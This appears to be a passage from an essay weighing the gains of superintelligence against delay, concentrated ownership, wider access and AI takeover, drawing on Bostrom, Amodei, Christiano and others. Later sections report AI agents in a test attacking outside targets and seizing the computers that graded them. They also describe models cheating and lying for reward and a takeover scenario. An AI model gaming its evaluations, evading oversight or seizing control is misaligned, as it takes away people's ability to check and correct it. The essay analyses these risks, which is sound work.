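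Bostrom then compares share ownership with nationalisation. If the United States took over the AI and gave every American an equal share, about 4.2 percent of the world's population would own all of it. The global Gini coefficient for ownership of the AI would be about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. Ownership through the open stock market would therefore be slightly more even than under an equal national programme, and much more widely spread across countries. Taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

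The comparison shows that public ownership in one country leaves out most of humanity. But 0.9 is extremely unequal, and Bostrom acknowledges that each person in a poor country would have very little influence. He thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

The larger weakness is that the comparison treats all shares as equally powerful. Anthropic now has shareholders around the world, but its founders and a trust still control it. Bostrom would ideally spread votes widely too, but his own example includes founder shares that carry a thousand votes each. A company could therefore satisfy all its investors and still leave one person in control of what its AI does.

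His model would also weaken a check that others rely on, because governments would promise never to seize an AI company. That promise is risky if governments are the main reason a company couldn't take over. The host government could still halt dangerous work, but that would be harder when the company has allies in fifty finance ministries. The promise would also rule out Sanders's plan to give the public half of every large AI company.

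Bostrom's model gives foreign governments a stronger safeguard than votes. Some of the data centres would be on their territory, and they could seize them if the United States broke its promises. He also mentions a possible device that would let several parties jointly switch off important AI hardware remotely. Either measure could restrain a founder or president who ignored the law, unless his AI could already run without those machines.

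## Weighing the gains against delay, wider access and loss of control

None of these safeguards is certain to work, so anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence has to weigh the possible gains against the chance that they fail. Let G be how much better off people would be if the owners shared the benefits, L how much worse off they would be under lasting rule by a few, and q the chance of such rule. Both G and L compare the outcome with never building a superintelligence. Going ahead is better on average if

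(1 − q)G > qL

If q is 23 percent, as nonplus estimates, the condition holds as long as L is less than about 3.3 times G (0.77/0.23). That limit would rise to nine times G if q were 10 percent and fall to G if q were 50 percent.

People who agree about q can still disagree about L. A 70-year-old with heart disease might prefer a cure under a dictator to no cure. Someone who also counts future generations would probably set L far higher than G.

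The formula leaves out owners who neither rule nor share. If the chance of this is 27 percent, and people are then no better or worse off than now, the chance of shared benefits is 50 percent and L must be less than about 2.2 times G. The formula also leaves out rulers who share. If a third of rulers were generous enough to leave their subjects no worse off overall than today, the limit would rise again to about 3.3 times G. The two omissions happen to cancel out with these invented numbers. But people who had lost their jobs to AI and received nothing would be worse off than now, which would lower the limit.

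### What a year of waiting costs

Now suppose that waiting lowers q by Δ but costs D, because people die or stay poor in the meantime. Each point taken off q replaces a loss of L with a gain of G, so waiting is worth it if

Δ(G + L) > D

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A superintelligence couldn't have saved all of them. Nearly 5 million of those who die each year are children under five, mostly in poor countries, and many have illnesses that doctors in rich countries can prevent or treat. These children mainly need clinics, clean water and parents with more money, so AI would help them only if it made these needs cheaper to meet or its owners paid to meet them.

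Suppose AI would eventually halve yearly deaths, to 31 million. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 31 million additional deaths in total, whether the decline takes five years or fifty. If the decline is slow, few of those deaths would occur in the first year, but the delay would push back every later stage of the decline too.

This is probably too high for a modest slowdown. Companies could keep using their existing AI, and if it were finding promising drugs faster than hospitals could test them, a better model arriving a year late would delay few cures. Bostrom also expects that even if almost superintelligent systems could greatly reduce deaths, trials and distribution would delay the reduction.

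If G is worth fifty years of such benefits, a year's delay loses a fiftieth of G. If L is as large as G, the delay is worth it when it lowers q by more than one percentage point. If L is three times G, the threshold falls to half a point. It is hard to know whether any policy would lower q by a point. A year's delay would lower q only if people used it to pass tax laws, spread ownership or set up independent oversight.

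### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the table, but he will also die if he keeps putting it off. Bostrom thinks the usual comparison, with Russian roulette, is wrong.

Bostrom considers only people alive today, and starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one:

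1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
3. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means when x is below about 97 percent.

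The 97 percent limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Even a patient who would accept a 97 percent risk should wait if a safer operation is coming soon. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly one in forty dies each year. Suppose the risk of launching a superintelligence is 20 percent now and safety research cuts it by a fifth every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 84 percent, a rise of one-twentieth, which outweighs the loss of one person in forty. Waiting a second and third year is still worthwhile, but a fourth is not, because by then the risk is about 10 percent and another year would lower it by only two points.

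Bostrom's own models are more detailed, but the best delay in them is usually under ten years too. It is longer if people care less about distant years, or if each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If safety research is very slow, an early launch is usually better, because waiting achieves little. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

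Nick Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. So he often recommends building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This could be dangerous if only a few people own the AI. During the pause, they would have a superintelligence that nobody else could use, which would make a coup easier.

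In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One critic in the online discussion of Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim it is correct to consider only existing people, but thinks doing so may be part of a more plausible view. He also notes in the paper that his 2003 work supports very long delays if one counts all possible future people and the delays make extinction less likely.

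Ownership also makes little difference to his calculation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the owners keep the life-extending treatments for themselves. The average person who survives the launch can expect 720 more years instead of 1,400, and the acceptable risk of death falls only from 97 to about 94 percent. The possible gain is so large that almost any chance of receiving it seems worth taking. People who find that conclusion absurd have a reason to doubt that life expectancy is what we should maximise.

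The owners may also want to take bigger risks than everyone else would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be reasonable for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. An ageing billionaire who owned the AI would have a strong reason to launch it before he died, even if his grandchildren would be safer with another ten years of research.

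### Amodei's extra year or two

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

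He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he believed they could learn a great deal from today's models. He argued that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities, developers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits with government support, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

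By the earlier estimate, a two-year delay could lead to up to 62 million deaths, and would be worthwhile if it lowered q by two points (with L equal to G). But Amodei wants the time mainly for alignment, which would do little to stop an obedient AI from serving only its owners. He adds that the public also needs time to decide how to use the technology.

The measures he has proposed since would gain much less than a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying out a waiting period of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far each would set AI back if developers kept to it throughout:

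| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. In the same model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

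Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small.

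The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. President Trump wrote that China is the only one happy about fears of AI going rogue, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Amodei accepts part of the objection, and thinks any agreement with China must either make undetected cheating impossible or be so limited that cheating wouldn't be a military disaster. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state-run Global Times describing the proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

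A pause also gives thieves more time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warns in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that someone might well steal a very powerful model if the company that built it delayed its release. If he is right, companies should slow down before they have such a model, and Bostrom's plan to build quickly and pause at the end would need much better security than companies have now.

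### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a slowdown arranged privately among companies would lock in the advantage of the few with the most computing power and money. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

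The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive for slowing down together. The leading companies spend enormous sums to stay ahead of one another, and several lose money. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss safety, and the article compares this to cartels of the 1930s.

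Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If everyone stops, a rival six months behind stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If everyone works at half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the leaders' present level, and by then the leaders are as far ahead as before. If only the leaders work at half speed, the rival catches up in a year.

Amodei's proposals are closer to the last of these. Lawfare reports that he has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for small companies that aren't working on the most advanced models. Those companies would face the same limits as the leaders only after catching up.

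The critics also tend to assume that rivals would keep pace if nobody slowed down. But if AI started to improve itself very quickly, a six-month lead could become impossible to close, and limits on the leaders might help the others keep up. So a general freeze would probably entrench the leaders, while limits on the most advanced models might weaken their position, provided that the leaders didn't write the rules.

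Concentration may also make it easier to slow AI development. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, said in an interview published by Reed that he thinks agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. They would include the heads of the main AI companies and a few national leaders. Such an agreement would be impractical if ten thousand groups could build a superintelligence.

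### Giving more people access

Wider access could weaken the owners without delaying the gains. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI company Perplexity, objected that a handful of companies now decide who can work with the most advanced AI and on what. One of his examples is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it was entitled to make that decision.

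Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could examine mistakes and challenge the experts. Universities, however, now have almost no access to the strongest AI systems. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, charities and companies, to give independent scientists advanced models and enough computing power to study them. This is more modest than Zuckerberg's promise of a personal agent for everyone. Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs".

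The danger grows with the number of groups that have access, even if they are all equally trustworthy. Suppose each group with an unrestricted superintelligence has a one in 100,000 chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 0.01 percent with ten groups and nearly 10 percent with ten thousand.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider an extreme case in which a superintelligence discovers a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing anyone from using it might require surveillance of the whole world or central control of the technology. The concentration of power that others want to avoid might then keep people alive.

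There are already signs of misuse, though the best-documented cases have done limited harm. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while working on guidance software for rockets. Claude refused many of their requests but answered some, and the militants went back to it for help after a failed test. They never got the weapons to work. In biology, the evidence from developers is mainly warnings, such as Anthropic's about what Mythos 5 could do without its safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check such warnings, and a company that sells access to closed models benefits when people fear open ones.

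Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After the attack in July, Hugging Face needed AI to work out what the agents had done, but it couldn't use Anthropic's models because of their safeguards, according to The American Conservative. It used GLM, an open model from China, instead. If every powerful model had been closed, Hugging Face would have had to ask a developer for special permission during an emergency.

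In terms of the earlier calculation, wider access lowers q but adds a chance m of a catastrophe caused by misuse. If such a catastrophe would be as bad as lasting rule by a few, wider access is worth it when it lowers q by more than m. Many catastrophes would be less bad because the survivors could still change the rules, but that doesn't apply to a weapon that could kill everyone.

A commons for vetted researchers seems likely to do better on this test than giving everyone an unrestricted model. Konwinski doesn't explain who would vet them or how the commons would prevent theft. He also concedes that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so although it would make those companies easier to criticise, it might not stop one of them from pulling ahead.

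### If nobody stays in control

All of this assumes that somebody controls the AI. Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback, gave three lectures in November 2026 arguing that people could soon lose that control. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. He describes a takeover in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and trying to stop them would be as futile for anyone, including Donald Trump, as fighting the American military alone.

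Christiano thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because people will be more careful, but still considers it exceptionally high. In the interview he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He stresses that any such number is subjective, since there is no good model and no set of similar cases to learn from.

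Christiano's reasoning starts with how developers train AI. They reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the July attack, the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover could happen in much the same way if the agents were more ambitious and also came to see people as obstacles. Mowshowitz, who shares much of his worry, lists ways it could end better. For example, an AI might lose interest once it had its high score, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage.

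The 23 percent estimate of lasting rule assumes that developers have solved alignment, so the risk of a takeover comes on top of it. Let p be the chance of a takeover and K the loss it would cause. Going ahead is then better than never building a superintelligence if

(1 − p)[(1 − q)G − qL] > pK

With q at 23 percent and L equal to G, the part in square brackets is 0.54G. The table shows how large K can be before going ahead becomes the worse choice:

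| Chance of a takeover | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 53 times G |
| 10% | about 4.9 times G |
| 50% | about 0.5 times G |

At a 50 percent chance, going ahead makes sense only if a takeover would be at most about half as bad as shared benefits would be good. That is hard to believe if a takeover would kill many people. Waiting also looks much better. If G is again fifty years of benefits and K equals G, a two-year delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of a takeover from 50 to about 47 percent. Amodei's case for slowing down is therefore stronger as protection against a takeover than against oligarchy.

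Concentrated ownership also affects this gamble, because an owner who expects to gain great wealth or power if the AI obeys has more reason to accept a high p than a nurse who may never share in the gains, although both could die if it goes wrong.

### If freedom has no exchange rate

These calculations measure cures, lives and political freedom on one scale. Dean Ball refuses to trade long-run autonomy for any material gain. Many people who wouldn't go that far still doubt that we can say how much material gain would make up for a given loss of autonomy. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if neither is greater than the other and they aren't equal.

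The philosopher Joseph Raz described a way to recognise such cases. Suppose you can't say whether you would prefer a free society with today's medicine or a kind dictatorship where people live to 150. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as a cure for hay fever in the dictatorship, would make you choose it. Most people would still be unable to choose. If they are right, there is no true ratio of L to G for better research to reveal, so nobody can check whether it is below 3.3.

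Giving freedom absolute priority avoids the need for a ratio but leads to strange choices. Someone who did so would have to accept a century without new cures to lower q from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. They would still need to estimate q, because refusing to build the AI could let a dictator elsewhere build it first.

The estimates of deaths and risks remain useful even without an exchange rate. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest asking what people with very different values would all have reason to want more of, rather than choosing one set of values and calculating from that. In the same spirit, one can keep the gains and the risks in separate columns and rule out any plan that is worse in both. The numbers here are invented:

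| Plan | Deaths prevented by 2060 | Chance of lasting rule by a few |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, no delay | 500 million | 23% |
| Many owners, two years' delay | 440 million | 15% |
| One owner, five years' delay | 350 million | 20% |

The second plan prevents more deaths than the third with less risk, so people can reject the third without weighing freedom against lives. To choose between the first two, they would have to decide whether lowering the chance of lasting rule by eight percentage points is worth 60 million lives.
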